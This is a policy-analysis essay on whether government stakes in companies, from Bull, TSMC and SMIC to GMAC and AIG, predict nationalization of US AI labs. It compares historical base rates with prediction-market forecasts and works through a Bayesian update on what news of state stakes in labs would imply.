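The French state cared about Bull long before it owned the company, because Bull's computers were important to the nuclear weapons programme. When the American company General Electric offered to rescue Bull in the early 1960s, President Charles de Gaulle at first forbade it. He gave way in 1964, and the government created a separate company for military research, according to Martin's *Compagnie Des Machines Bull S.A.*

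Two years later France launched the Plan Calcul, a national computing plan meant to serve defence and reduce dependence on the United States. According to Bull's company history, the plan created a manufacturer, CII, and a public research institute, Iria (now Inria). CII later merged with Bull's computer business, which by then belonged partly to the American firm Honeywell.

Sources disagree about who owned the merged company. Martin writes that the French state held 53 per cent and Honeywell 47 per cent. According to a mid-1980s report by the Sénat, the upper house of France's parliament, the 53 per cent belonged to Compagnie des Machines Bull, which the industrial group Saint-Gobain controlled from 1980. The Sénat's account is more detailed and probably right. If so, the state nationalized a mostly private company in 1982, rather than one in which it already held a majority.

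The French left had named Honeywell Bull in its joint programme a decade earlier, alongside the promise to nationalize Dassault. The new government got control of Bull partly by nationalizing Saint-Gobain. Honeywell then cut its stake to 19.9 per cent by selling shares. The stake later fell to 3 per cent because Bull issued new shares to the French side and Honeywell bought none.

This kind of dilution can turn a minority stake into a majority without a seizure. For Honeywell's stake to shrink from 19.9 per cent to 3 per cent, Bull had to issue more than five new shares for every existing one. If a struggling AI lab had 100 shares and the US government owned five of them, the government would need to buy just over 90 new shares to gain a majority, compared with just over 100 if it had no stake. The initial 5 per cent would therefore make little difference compared with the lack of other willing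 investors.

Once France owned Bull, it required the company to absorb computer businesses from two other groups, businesses that together brought in nearly a fifth of Bull's revenue. Bull's general manager, Francis Lorentz, said the purchases came at the worst possible time. The state put 1.5 billion francs of capital into Bull in 1983 and promised another billion in each of the next three years. Public money for Bull's research rose from 67 million francs in 1982 to 288 million in 1984.

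Common ownership did not make state companies cooperate. Matra, an arms and electronics group that the French state also controlled, made a deal with a Norwegian company to sell minicomputers in competition with Bull. Lorentz complained that Bull's plans had assumed there would be only one French manufacturer. A US government with shares in several labs could have the same trouble getting them to divide up their research, and other shareholders might also sue.

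By 1993 Bull had lost 15 billion francs in three years. The industry ministry promised 7 billion francs of new capital as a last payment before privatization, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 3900*. Companies including NEC and Motorola then bought shares. The first phase of the sale reduced the state's direct stake to about 40 per cent, according to Tech Monitor, and the stake later fell to 16 per cent. In 2014 the IT group Atos bought Bull.

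Atos later ran into serious debt trouble. In 2024 the French state obtained a single preferred share in Bull, which gave it special rights over sensitive activities. On 31 March 2026 the state bought all of Bull for up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later results (Atos Group (2026)). The industry minister said the purchase would keep in France skills that the defence industry needs (Bull (2026)). Bull builds machines for nuclear weapons development as well as for AI (AFP, *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026)).

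This is the closest precedent for a golden share in a compute firm leading to nationalization. The share may have made the French state the obvious buyer, but Atos's debts and the nuclear programme gave it stronger reasons to buy. The programme also needed Bull long before the share existed. In the 1980s the United States stopped supplying supercomputers to France's nuclear agency, which turned to Bull instead, according to Tuoi Tre News' *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions* (2026).

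State ownership of Bull is recent and has not so far produced a French AGI project. The cloud company OVHcloud and the AI company Domyn are trying to train frontier-class models on JUPITER, a supercomputer that Bull built for a German research centre. Owning the manufacturer does not by itself let the French government decide what they train. JUPITER also uses Nvidia chips, so France still depends on an American company for the most important part.

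Bull's orders also give the French state a reason to let it keep selling to customers. Marchandon reports in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* that the European Union awarded Bull a €387.8 million contract for an AI supercomputer in August 2026. Foreign customers might go elsewhere if France reserved Bull's factory for a secret programme.

### STMicroelectronics and its two governments

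SGS-Thomson, which bought Inmos, is now called STMicroelectronics. French and Italian state-owned groups created it in 1987 by merging their chip businesses, and the two governments still hold 27.5 per cent through a joint holding company. Like Britain's last shares in British Aerospace, this stake is what remains of much greater state ownership, but France and Italy have kept it.

In April 2025, during a slump in chip sales, Italy's economy minister announced "criticism and opposition" towards Jean-Marc Chéry, the chief executive of STMicroelectronics, according to Reuters' *Italy says it opposes the CEO of STMicro* (2025). An Italian official had said Italy wanted French support to replace him. The company also turned down Italy's candidate for its supervisory board.

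Italy got some of what it wanted. STMicroelectronics confirmed its planned investments in Lombardy and Sicily and offered to negotiate with Italian unions over jobs, as Fonte reported. In October it accepted two other Italian board members, according to The Star's *STMicro names new Italian board members, defusing tension with Rome* (2025). One of them, the former ambassador Armando Varricchio, became chairman in May 2026, and a Frenchman, Nicolas Dufourcq, became vice-chairman (STMicroelectronics, 2026).

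But Chéry kept his job, even though Italy, which shares a large stake in the company with France, had openly opposed him for eighteen months. In October 2026 the supervisory board asked him to stay for another year, subject to a shareholder vote in 2027 (STMicroelectronics (2026)). President Trump had more success at Nvidia, where the US government had no comparable stake. Sharing the stake with France probably weakened Italy, because the two governments wanted different things. Bostrom's plan to spread ownership of an AGI company among many countries might restrain each of them in the same way.

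### TSMC came out of a state laboratory

Taiwan's government backed chip research before it bought shares in a chip maker. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed laboratory, licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and soon built a small demonstration factory. In 1987 the institute's president, Morris Chang, founded TSMC with technology and staff from the laboratory.

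Taiwan's government put up about 48 per cent of the money to start TSMC, and the Dutch company Philips put up about 28 per cent. Officials wanted Taiwan to have an advanced chip industry, and they pressed wealthy Taiwanese businesses to provide the rest. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, planned for the company to make chips that other companies had designed.

Taiwan's government sold shares in TSMC as the company grew into the most important chip manufacturer in the world. The government's National Development Fund now owns about 6 per cent and has a seat on the board. Taiwan therefore did not need a majority stake to get the industry it wanted.

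A government-led project can therefore produce a private company, as well as the other way round. If the Genesis Mission's laboratories developed something valuable, the US government might end up with a minority stake in a spin-off. That stake shouldn't be counted as a step towards nationalization, because the technology would have moved from the government to a private company.

### China's chip funds

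In 2014 China's central government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It has raised money three times:

| Round | Capital |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About 139 billion yuan |
| 2019 | About 204 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The fund totals about 687 billion yuan, or close to $100 billion. Most of it came from the finance ministry, state banks, state companies and local governments. The fund mostly buys minority stakes in chip factories and in the companies that make their equipment and materials. Its purpose is to replace imported chips, which became more urgent after the United States restricted exports to China.

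The Big Fund's best-known investment is in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The state-owned company Datang bought about 17 per cent of SMIC in 2008, and the Big Fund became a shareholder in 2015. In recent years the two have together held somewhat more than a fifth of the company. State funds have also owned large parts of individual SMIC factories through joint ventures, so the state's financial role is bigger than its stake in the parent company suggests.

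SMIC is a better comparison for Intel than TSMC is, because the Chinese state wants SMIC to make chips that China cannot safely buy abroad. SMIC also makes AI chips for Huawei, so the state has a stake in the compute that Chinese labs use. But the state did not need a majority of the parent company to get SMIC to build what it wanted. Subsidies, joint ventures and the loss of foreign suppliers all pushed SMIC to do so.

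One smaller Chinese investment did lead to full state ownership. A district government in Wuhan held 10 per cent of Hongxin, a start-up that promised to make advanced chips. Hongxin ran out of money, and in November 2020 companies owned by the district took over the other 90 per cent, but the project still failed. The district's earlier investment gave it a reason to salvage what it could, but it probably would not have bought a healthy company that private investors were willing to fund.

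### One per cent of an internet company

China also uses "special management shares", a kind of golden share. A state investor usually buys about 1 per cent of an internet company's main Chinese subsidiary and gets far greater rights than its share of the votes would give it. In 2021 one such investor bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, cost about 10.7 million yuan and gave the investor a veto over some content decisions.

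If officials mainly want to control what people read, a director who can veto content gives them much of that control, so they have little reason to buy the other 99 per cent of the company.

The state has also taken such shares in ByteDance and Alibaba, which both train leading AI models. But it took them mostly to supervise news, video and social media, not to direct AI research. Chinese regulators already had great power over both companies before the state owned any shares. The small stakes probably made supervision easier without being the main source of that power.

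### How China steers its AI labs

State money has also reached the labs. In March 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together agreed to put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a Beijing lab. That year the central government's chip fund also helped set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. City governments generally invest to attract companies and jobs, so they may end up supporting rival labs rather than merging them into a single project.

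The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Officials can influence a lab through security reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchases and access to compute. They can also tell state-owned companies to work with the lab. Because Beijing has so many tools, it has less need to seize a company than Washington might have in a crisis.

The essay also gives reasons why a seizure would be harmful. The labs depend on top engineers, foreign research, commercial customers and the freedom to try different designs. A nationalized lab could lose its best people and start working mainly for its supervisors. Chinese officials seem to know about this danger, since their policy documents discuss better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms.

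Much of the state's steering of AI labs is supposed to happen through compute. Beijing is encouraging large state-owned companies to build more of it, and the current five-year plan mentions government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, and national monitoring and dispatch. This lets the state support labs without owning them, but it also gives officials the option of withholding compute.

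The Cairo Review lists five situations in which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- A lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model contributes to a serious safety or political incident.
- A war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, threatens China's access to compute or advanced models.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
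- Chinese labs escape control over their compute by using foreign clouds, offshore clusters or foreign capital.

Even then, the essay predicts that stricter licences, compulsory government access, controlled allocation of compute and direct instructions would come before any formal expropriation. It does not treat existing state shareholdings as a trigger. Most of the five situations involve fear or disobedience, as in Aschenbrenner's account of the United States.

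This forecast relies heavily on official documents, and outsiders can see little of how the Chinese leadership makes such decisions. China could also have a government-led project while its labs looked private from outside, if officials told the labs what to train. In mid-2026, the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in military work, and noted that American labs were more involved.

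### When the state's share grew

| Company | State holding | What the state wanted | Where ownership went |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 10.5% in 1968, about 25% in 1976 | New computers and a British supplier | Away from the state by 1980 |
| Inmos | 76% before its sale | A British chipmaker and jobs | Away from the state in 1984 |
| Bull, 1982 | A minority at most before 1982, on the Sénat's account | A national champion | State control, then privatization |
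| Bull, 2026 | One special share from 2024 | Defence skills and supercomputers | Full state ownership |
| STMicroelectronics | 27.5%, shared by France and Italy | Factories, jobs and board seats | A lasting minority stake |
| TSMC | About 48% in 1987, about 6% now | An advanced chip industry | Away from the state |
| SMIC | About 17% in 2008, somewhat over a fifth recently | Chips made in China | A lasting minority stake |
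| Hongxin | 10% before November 2020 | An advanced chip factory | Full state ownership |
| ByteDance subsidiary | 1% from 2021 | Supervision of content | A lasting minority stake |

None of these shareholdings turned into a state-run research project. France founded a separate institute, Iria, for computing research, and Taiwan's laboratory existed before TSMC. The companies had to sell products, and their governments usually wanted them to, because a computer maker with no customers needs more public money every year.

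Governments tended to reduce their stakes when a company could attract private money and to increase them when it could not. Taiwan was able to sell shares in TSMC as the company grew, and Britain sold Inmos after a buyer offered more than the state had invested. France repeatedly put capital into Bull as it lost money in the 1980s, and the second takeover of Bull and the takeover of Hongxin both followed financial trouble. The main exception is Bull's 1982 nationalization, which fulfilled an election promise.

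The American labs are also ahead of their foreign competitors, unlike nearly all these companies. Benn said ICL was about a twentieth of IBM's size, and Bull, Inmos and SMIC were also trying to catch up with foreign leaders. The US government doesn't need to buy a lab to catch up, and investors were still paying high prices for the labs' shares in late 2026. If the Chinese government thought its labs were falling too far behind, it would have a reason to intervene that the US government lacks.

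## How likely is it, by past frequency and by forecast?

Past cases and forecasts both support a wide range of probabilities. In six of twelve cases where a state started with a small stake in a company, it ended up in control. That rate is too high to apply directly to AI labs, because historians write more about takeovers than about uneventful shareholdings. Forecasts of the chance that the US government will take over an AI lab by about 2030 range from roughly 20 to 65 per cent, and much of the gap comes from different definitions of a takeover.

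### What became of small state holdings

The table below covers special shares and minority stakes in companies that the state did not already control. It excludes stakes that remained after a privatization, such as the French and Italian holding in STMicroelectronics. It also excludes the US stake in Intel, which is too recent to have an outcome.

One case is GMAC, a lender that had been General Motors' finance arm. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury bought preferred shares in GMAC, which normally carry no vote. GMAC kept needing money, and the Treasury's holding of its ordinary shares rose from about 35 per cent in mid-2009 to 56 per cent at the end of that year and 74 per cent a year later. The Treasury had sold all of these ordinary shares by the end of 2014.

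| Case | First state holding | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian railways | Shares in some companies, 1840s | Full ownership of most lines | About 37 to the big purchases |
| US railways | Minority shares, 1930s | No takeover | Not known |
| CFP, later Total | Minority, around 1930 | Sold | Over 60 |
| ICL | 10.5%, 1968 | Sold | 12 |
| Aramco | 25%, 1973 | Full ownership | 1 to a majority, 7 to the whole |
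| Dassault | About 20%, 1979 | Majority of votes, later given up | 2 |
| TSMC | About 48%, 1987 | Mostly sold, about 6% held | 39 so far |
| SMIC | About 17%, 2008 | Held | 18 so far |
| GMAC | Preferred shares, 2008 | Majority, then sold | 1 to a majority |
| Hongxin | 10%, around 2017 | Full ownership | About 3 |
| ByteDance subsidiary | 1%, 2021 | Held | 5 so far |
| Bull | One special share, 2024 | Full ownership | 2 |

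The frequency of one half covers each company's whole history, so estimating the chance of a takeover by 2030 requires a yearly rate. In the eleven cases with known dates, states held these stakes for a total of about 185 years, counting each stake until the state took control, sold it or, if it still holds the stake, until today. Six takeovers in 185 years is a rate of about 3 per cent a year, or 9 per cent over three years.

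Five of the six takeovers came within about three years of the state's first holding, so the rate was far from steady. In several of them, the cause was already present when the state bought in. GMAC was short of money, Bull's parent company had too much debt, and the Saudi government had a signed timetable for reaching a majority. If Intel follows this pattern, the riskiest period for a takeover ends around August 2028, and a stake that is still small by then will probably stay small or shrink.

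None of the twelve holdings led to a state-run research project. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a chance of one in 14, or about 7 per cent, that the next one would. But railways and oilfields had no research programme that a state might want to direct, so the record is weak evidence about AI labs.

### Takeovers without an earlier stake

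The American government took over several companies in one step, during financial rescues. In May 1984 depositors pulled their money out of Continental Illinois, one of the country's ten largest banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation put in $1 billion of new capital and got about 80 per cent of the bank's parent company. It replaced the senior managers and sold its last shares in 1991.

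In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in exchange for a stake of almost 80 per cent. The government's share later rose to 92 per cent, and the Treasury sold the last of it in December 2012 at an overall profit. A large AIG shareholder sued, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to take the shares. The judge awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the ruling on other grounds. If officials took over a failing AI lab the same way, the courts might well need years to decide whether the takeover was legal.

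General Motors followed in 2009. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost more than $10 billion on the rescue.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the giant mortgage companies, are the American case in which the state kept control longest. In September 2008 their regulator put both into conservatorship, which gave the regulator the powers of their directors and shareholders. Congress had widened the regulator's powers less than six weeks earlier. The Treasury also received warrants to buy 79.9 per cent of each company for almost nothing, but the government had control without exercising them. Both companies were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, cites this takeover as a precedent for AI.

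| Case | First state holding | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian, later BP | About 51%, 1914 | Sold | 73 |
| French railways | 51%, 1938 | Full ownership | About 45 |
| Rolls-Royce | All of the engine business, 1971 | Sold | 16 |
| Kuwait's oil | 60%, 1974 | Full ownership | 1 |
| Conrail | Up to 85%, from 1976 | Sold | 11 |
| British Aerospace | 100%, 1977 | Sold | 8 |
| Continental Illinois | About 80%, 1984 | Sold | 7 |
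| AIG | Almost 80%, 2008 | Sold | 4 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Full legal control, 2008 | Held | 17 by 2025 |
| General Motors | About 61%, 2009 | Sold | 4 |

Only six of the 16 takeovers in the two tables began with a small holding. Kalash's claim that nationalization usually begins with steps such as equity stakes and subsidies fits these cases only if loans and guarantees count as such steps. All five American companies or pairs of companies in the second table had failed financially or were about to, and the government sold four of them within 11 years. A rescued lab would therefore probably return to private owners, but even a few years of state control could matter if AGI arrived during them.

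### Stakes that people forget

The twelve small holdings are not a random sample. Historians write about Aramco and Dassault partly because the state took control of them, and they rarely write about a government that bought a small stake in a company and sold it a few years later.

The 2008 crisis shows roughly how many cases are missing. Under its main bank-rescue programme, the Treasury bought preferred shares or similar securities in 707 banks and did not use them to nationalize the banks. Adding these to the twelve cases lowers the share that ended in state control from half to less than 1 per cent. That overcorrects, because the Treasury offered the money to sound banks on standard terms and got almost no voting rights in return. Still, the base rate depends much more on which stakes are counted than on any detail of the individual cases.

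No agency publishes an official list of the US government's current stakes in companies either, and there is no agreement on how many it has, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tracks every announced deal and its terms in its *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026).

These forty or so stakes can test the rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, they should produce slightly more than one takeover a year. If takeovers were independent, the chance of seeing none in three years would be only about 2 per cent. Seeing none by the end of 2029 would therefore be good evidence that the rate is too high for stakes of this kind.

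Broader studies suggest that states often keep some influence over companies for a long time without moving towards full ownership. Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio's *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2009) found that governments still controlled 62.4 per cent of the privatized companies it studied in rich countries at the end of 2000, after the largest wave of privatization in history. Governments in civil-law countries tended to keep large shareholdings, and those in common-law countries such as Britain tended to keep golden shares. Britain kept golden shares in some of the companies marked "sold" in the tables, including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, so selling the shares did not always end the state's influence.

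In *Reinventing State Capitalism* (2014), Aldo Musacchio and Sergio Lazzarini count minority state shareholding as a form of state capitalism in its own right. Governments hold such stakes through development banks, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, and may hold them indefinitely. One of their main examples is Brazil, which sold control of the mining company Vale in 1997 but kept influence through its development bank and the pension funds of state companies. In 2011 the government used that influence to help push out Vale's chief executive, who had resisted pressure to build steel mills in Brazil. It did not renationalize Vale afterwards. A similar stake in an AI lab could let officials remove a chief executive they disliked while leaving the company in private hands.

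### How often the state builds the technology itself

Counting companies misses projects that a state starts without buying anyone. In 2025 Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, instead counted technologies. They took 35 American innovations and asked whether the government had led the work that produced each one. The share that the government led depended heavily on the type of innovation:

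- 23 per cent of historically important AI systems
- 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies
- 57 per cent of technologies with both civilian and military uses
- 63 per cent of ambitious science and engineering projects
- 78 per cent of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1 per cent of US GDP

AGI fits all five groups. When each group gets equal weight, the study's statistical tool gives a 59 per cent chance that the government leads the project, with a 90 per cent interval of 21 to 88 per cent. Such counts also depend on which stage of a technology is treated as its invention. For example, the Wright brothers built their aeroplane privately, but the government paid for most American aircraft factories in the Second World War.

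Anderson-Samways and Delaney then put the question to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy in a three-hour workshop. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build the first system that speeds up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and also acquired the finished model. This definition is close to the test of who can start a training run and decide how the result is used.

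The average estimate was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. Policy experts averaged 40 per cent and forecasters 28. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that discussion barely changed anyone's estimate, although eight of the eleven participants raised theirs because of the historical data.

The participants also divided their 34 per cent among five ways in which the government could run the project:

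| Form of the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A government-led consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A private lab nationalized partway through the project | 4% |
| A private lab that the government legally compels | 3% |

The nationalization figure is a little low because the study would count a lab the government bought before the decisive project began as a government laboratory. Even so, about two-thirds of the total came from consortia and contractors, which need no transfer of ownership. Participants expected the government to avoid picking a single winner and to prefer the expertise of several companies. They also doubted that the public or the industry's lobbyists would accept nationalization.

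This limits how much shareholdings could matter. If stakes in the labs doubled the chance of nationalization partway through, from 4 to 8 per cent, and didn't change the chances of the other four routes, the chance of a government-led project would rise only from 34 to 38 per cent. To have a large effect, stakes would have to make a consortium or a contract more likely, and none of the participants' reported reasons mentions a state shareholding. But the workshop came before the Intel deal, so the idea was less familiar then.

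Four participants thought that such a system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had set up a project. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a model after a company had finished it. If either group is right, faster AI progress should lower the forecast for a government-led project, even while officials take more interest in the labs. The study also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 13 per cent chance that a government project would develop the first transformative AI.

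### Forecasts for the labs

Most public forecasts are about government control of a company rather than the origin of AGI. In November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20 per cent chance that this would happen before 2029. The question had opened that June.

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, had a similar question about "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. The price implied a 37 per cent chance on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap, and 40 per cent in June, according to Octagon AI.

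The highest figure for an outright takeover comes from Manifold, a play-money site. In January 2025 its users gave a 42 per cent chance that a top US lab would be nationalized by 2030 (shown beside Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*). By mid-June 2026 the estimate had risen to 65 per cent, according to CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* Trump had by then talked about public stakes in the labs, and the Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models, so traders could have been reacting to either.

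Forecasts of a government takeover of OpenAI moved the other way. On Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, users put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 37 per cent in November 2024, 30 per cent in April 2025 and 21 per cent in February 2026. Some of this fall was due to there being less time left before 2030. If the yearly risk had stayed the same, the estimate would have fallen to about 30 per cent by February 2026. The further drop to 21 per cent means that traders also thought a takeover less likely in any given year, even though the government had bought its Intel shares in the meantime. That is mild evidence that they did not see the Intel deal as a step towards seizing OpenAI.

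Two smaller Manifold markets cover Anthropic. *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* uses the same definition and deadline as the OpenAI question. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* has an earlier deadline and counts the power to override the board on core decisions as control.

Two more Manifold markets show the effect of the definition of nationalization. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate odds for "soft" and "hard" nationalization. *Will SpaceX be nationalized during Trump's second term?* is about a rocket company, but it has a strict test that requires a majority stake or full control.

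The last column of the table below gives each forecast as a yearly chance, so that readers can compare forecasts with different deadlines. This assumes the risk is the same every year.

| Outcome and deadline | Source | Date | Forecasters | Chance | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any AI company or project, before 2029 | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 82 | 20% | 7% |
| Operational control of any AI company or project, before 2030 | Kalshi, via Octagon AI | June 2026 | Not given | 40% | 13% |
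| A top US lab nationalized, by 2030 | Manifold, via CoinRithm | June 2026 | 39 | 65% | 21% |
| A major lab nationalized, before 2029 | Manifold | Sept 2025 | 9 | 23% | 8% |
| "Soft" nationalization of any frontier company, by January 2030 | Manifold | Sept 2025 | 9 | 78% | 30% |
| "Hard" nationalization of any frontier company, by January 2030 | Manifold | Sept 2025 | 9 | 47% | 14% |
| Control of OpenAI, before 2030 | Manifold | Feb 2026 | 88 | 21% | 6% |
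| Control of Anthropic, before 2030 | Manifold | Sept 2025 | 14 | 23% | 6% |
| Functional control of Anthropic, by the end of 2027 | Manifold | Apr 2026 | 4 | 14% | 8% |
| SpaceX nationalized, by January 2029 | Manifold | Dec 2025 | 22 | 6% | 2% |

### Why the forecasts disagree

Some of these questions could resolve differently on the same event. In the contractor version of Aschenbrenner's Project, the labs would have a relationship with the government like Lockheed Martin's. Manifold's year-by-year question explicitly excludes that arrangement, but it would count a new government project that became the country's leading lab, even if the state bought no company. The OpenAI question could count the contractor version, because dominant government authority over the company's most advanced models is enough for it to resolve yes.

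The Metaculus and Kalshi questions also cover any AI company or project, however small. If the government took over a bankrupt start-up that made drone software, both could resolve yes, although nothing would have changed at the frontier labs.

The test for soft nationalization is the loosest. It has three groups of conditions, covering management, operations and finance, and a company needs to meet one condition in each of two groups. A golden share with a veto over major decisions (finance) and cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's usual ones (operations) would together be enough. Senator Sanders's bill would probably meet the test by itself, since it would give the state more than 25 per cent of the votes and seats on the board. But the state would own exactly half of the shares, which falls short of the majority ownership needed for hard nationalization.

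Under the soft definition, a large enough stake is itself part of nationalization, so the two will be correlated even if a stake never causes anything else to happen. This correlation can mislead anyone who uses stakes to predict nationalization.

The odds for individual companies on the same page suggest that traders expected takeovers to happen at the same time. They gave hard nationalization a 21 per cent chance at OpenAI, 25 at Anthropic, 19 at Google DeepMind, 30 at xAI and 39 at some other frontier company. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80 per cent, but traders put it at 47 per cent. That fits a single emergency in which the state takes over several labs. With only nine traders, though, carelessness may explain some of the pattern.

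Some of the odds are hard to reconcile. In January 2025, Manifold users put the chance of a top US lab being nationalized by 2030 at 42 per cent, and the chance of the US or Britain nationalizing any frontier lab by 2035 at only 44 per cent, even though the second question covered another country and five more years. The year-by-year market had three traders, and all its options from 2031 onwards stood at exactly 50 per cent, probably because nobody had traded them.

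Kalshi traders bet real money, but too little was at stake to make the forecast much more reliable. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts traded, and each pays $1 if it wins, so the total payout could not exceed $419. The implied chance fell by nine percentage points on 16 April 2026 and rose by nine two days later, with no news to explain either move.

A well-informed trader has little reason to correct such a price. In June 2026 a bet against a takeover cost 62 cents. Someone who thought the true chance of a takeover was 30 per cent would expect that bet to return 70 cents by 2030. That is a gain of about 3.5 per cent a year on money locked up for three and a half years, before fees and any interest the exchange pays.

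Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on why many markets attract so little informed money. Skilled traders need someone willing to lose money to them, such as a naive bettor, a sponsor who pays for the information, or a business that wants insurance. A lab's investors might want insurance against a takeover, but a market with a few hundred dollars in it is too small to insure a company worth hundreds of billions.

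The same article gives an example of how much a question's wording can matter. Early in 2026, Manifold users gave a 41 per cent chance that the November midterm elections would not count as free and fair. On Metaculus, where isolated problems would not change how the question resolved, the figure was 8 per cent.

The Metaculus estimate of 20 per cent is probably the most useful of these. It draws on many forecasters for a question of this kind, and it depends on who has control rather than on how the news labels the event. But it is a year old and predates the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the export order and the proposals for stakes in the labs. Kalshi's 40 per cent is more recent but is based on much less participation.

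### Forecasts of the stakes themselves

In June 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave a 20 per cent chance that the federal government would own any part of Anthropic by January 2027. It was doubtful mainly because nobody had reported talks and Anthropic could raise plenty of private money. But it thought a deal with OpenAI might lead officials to approach Anthropic too, to avoid favouring one company. The same month, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies.

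In autumn 2025, soon after the Intel deal, Metaculus' *Will the US government acquire stock* (2025) gave a 3 per cent chance that the US government would buy stock in any of a list of semiconductor companies before the end of the year. A year later the government had stakes in about 40 companies across several industries, so a forecast that stakes will stay rare deserves some suspicion.

The government might keep taking stakes in companies after a change of president. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives, looking ahead to 2028, were already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals.

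### Updating on a stake in a lab

We can estimate how much the probability of nationalization should change if the government bought shares in the leading labs. The inputs below are illustrative rather than measured.

If the chance of nationalization is 20 per cent, in line with Metaculus, the government nationalizes a lab in 20 of 100 possible futures. If it buys stakes in the labs first in 60 per cent of those 20 futures, and buys stakes in 35 per cent of the other 80, then it buys stakes in 12 of the first group and 28 of the second, for a total of 40. Of those 40 futures, 12 end in nationalization, which is 30 per cent. Of the 60 futures without stakes, 8 end in nationalization, or about 13 per cent.

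Working in odds gives the same result. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.25 to 1. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one outcome, is 60 ÷ 35, or about 1.71. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.43 to 1, or a 30 per cent chance.

A common cause could explain all of this rise from 20 to 30 per cent. In one hypothetical case that reproduces every number above, half of all possible governments are interventionist. They buy stakes 80 per cent of the time and nationalize a lab 30 per cent of the time, and neither decision affects the other. The remaining governments never buy stakes, and they nationalize a lab 10 per cent of the time.

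Explaining the whole link this way requires the rather extreme assumption that non-interventionist governments never buy shares, so it is reasonable to allow for some real effect. Suppose that buying stakes multiplies the odds of nationalization by 1.1. A government with a 20 per cent chance of nationalizing a lab without stakes would then have about a 22 per cent chance with them on the causal reading, compared with 30 per cent on the predictive one.

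The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and includes a case in which stakes partly replace a takeover, so buying them multiplies the odds by 0.9.

| Starting chance | Observer's estimate after news of stakes (ratio 1.71) | Chance if stakes help cause a takeover (ratio 1.1) | Chance if stakes partly replace one (ratio 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, as for SpaceX | 10% | 7% | 5% |
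| 20%, as on Metaculus | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| 40%, as on Kalshi | 53% | 42% | 38% |

The answer depends far more on the starting figure than on the causal ratio. Switching from the SpaceX figure to the Kalshi one changes the answer by more than 30 points, while changing the ratio from 1.1 to 0.9 moves it by at most about 5.

Six of the 16 takeovers in the two historical tables, or 38 per cent, began with a small state holding, which gives some guidance on the 60 per cent. The missing figure is the share of comparable companies never taken over in which the state also held stock. If that share were about 35 per cent, news of a stake would raise the estimated probability of a takeover only from 20 to 21 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, the estimate would rise to 48 per cent. A full count of state shareholdings in important companies, including the uneventful ones, would therefore improve the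 forecast more than another famous case would.

The inputs could also change if Democrats and Republicans both began buying stakes routinely, because a purchase would then be weaker evidence about the government in power. Raising the 35 per cent to 50, for example, lowers the observer's estimate from 30 to 23 per cent.

The terms of the first deal with a lab would help in estimating the causal ratio. Non-voting shares held in household accounts would be a reason to keep it near 1 or below, while board seats, or a right to buy more shares cheaply in an emergency, would be a reason to raise it. The best evidence would come from a crisis that hit two similar labs when the government owned part of only one. If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and then took control of OpenAI alone, the case for a causal effect would be much stronger. If it took control of both,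 or began with Anthropic, the shares probably made little difference.

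## What does each path do to safety?

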